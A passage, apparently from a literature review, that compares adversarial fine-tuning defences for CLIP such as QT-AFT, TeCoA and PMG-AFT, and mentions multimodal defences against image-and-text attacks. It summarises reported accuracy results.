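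*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) isolates the effect of captions better. Its method, QT-AFT, fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed ImageNet images, guided by full captions instead of class names. Captions gave better results when the paper compared the two. TeCoA and PMG-AFT, which use class names, kept over 30% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, about 10 points more than QT-AFT. But their clean accuracy on other datasets was about 43%, 7 points lower than QT-AFT's. Averaged over 16 such datasets, QT-AFT improved accuracy under attack by more than 3 points and clean accuracy by about 1.

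*Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* proposes training on perturbed images and perturbed text together to defend against attacks that change both the image and the wording, such as Co-Attack and SGA.

Robust training has also been tested more directly against text-guided attacks. The attacks on QT-AFT were text-guided, since CLIP's class predictions depend on text embeddings. GAMA also had almost no effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The only text-guided attacks used to test PDA were the transfer attacks that did little damage even without a defence.
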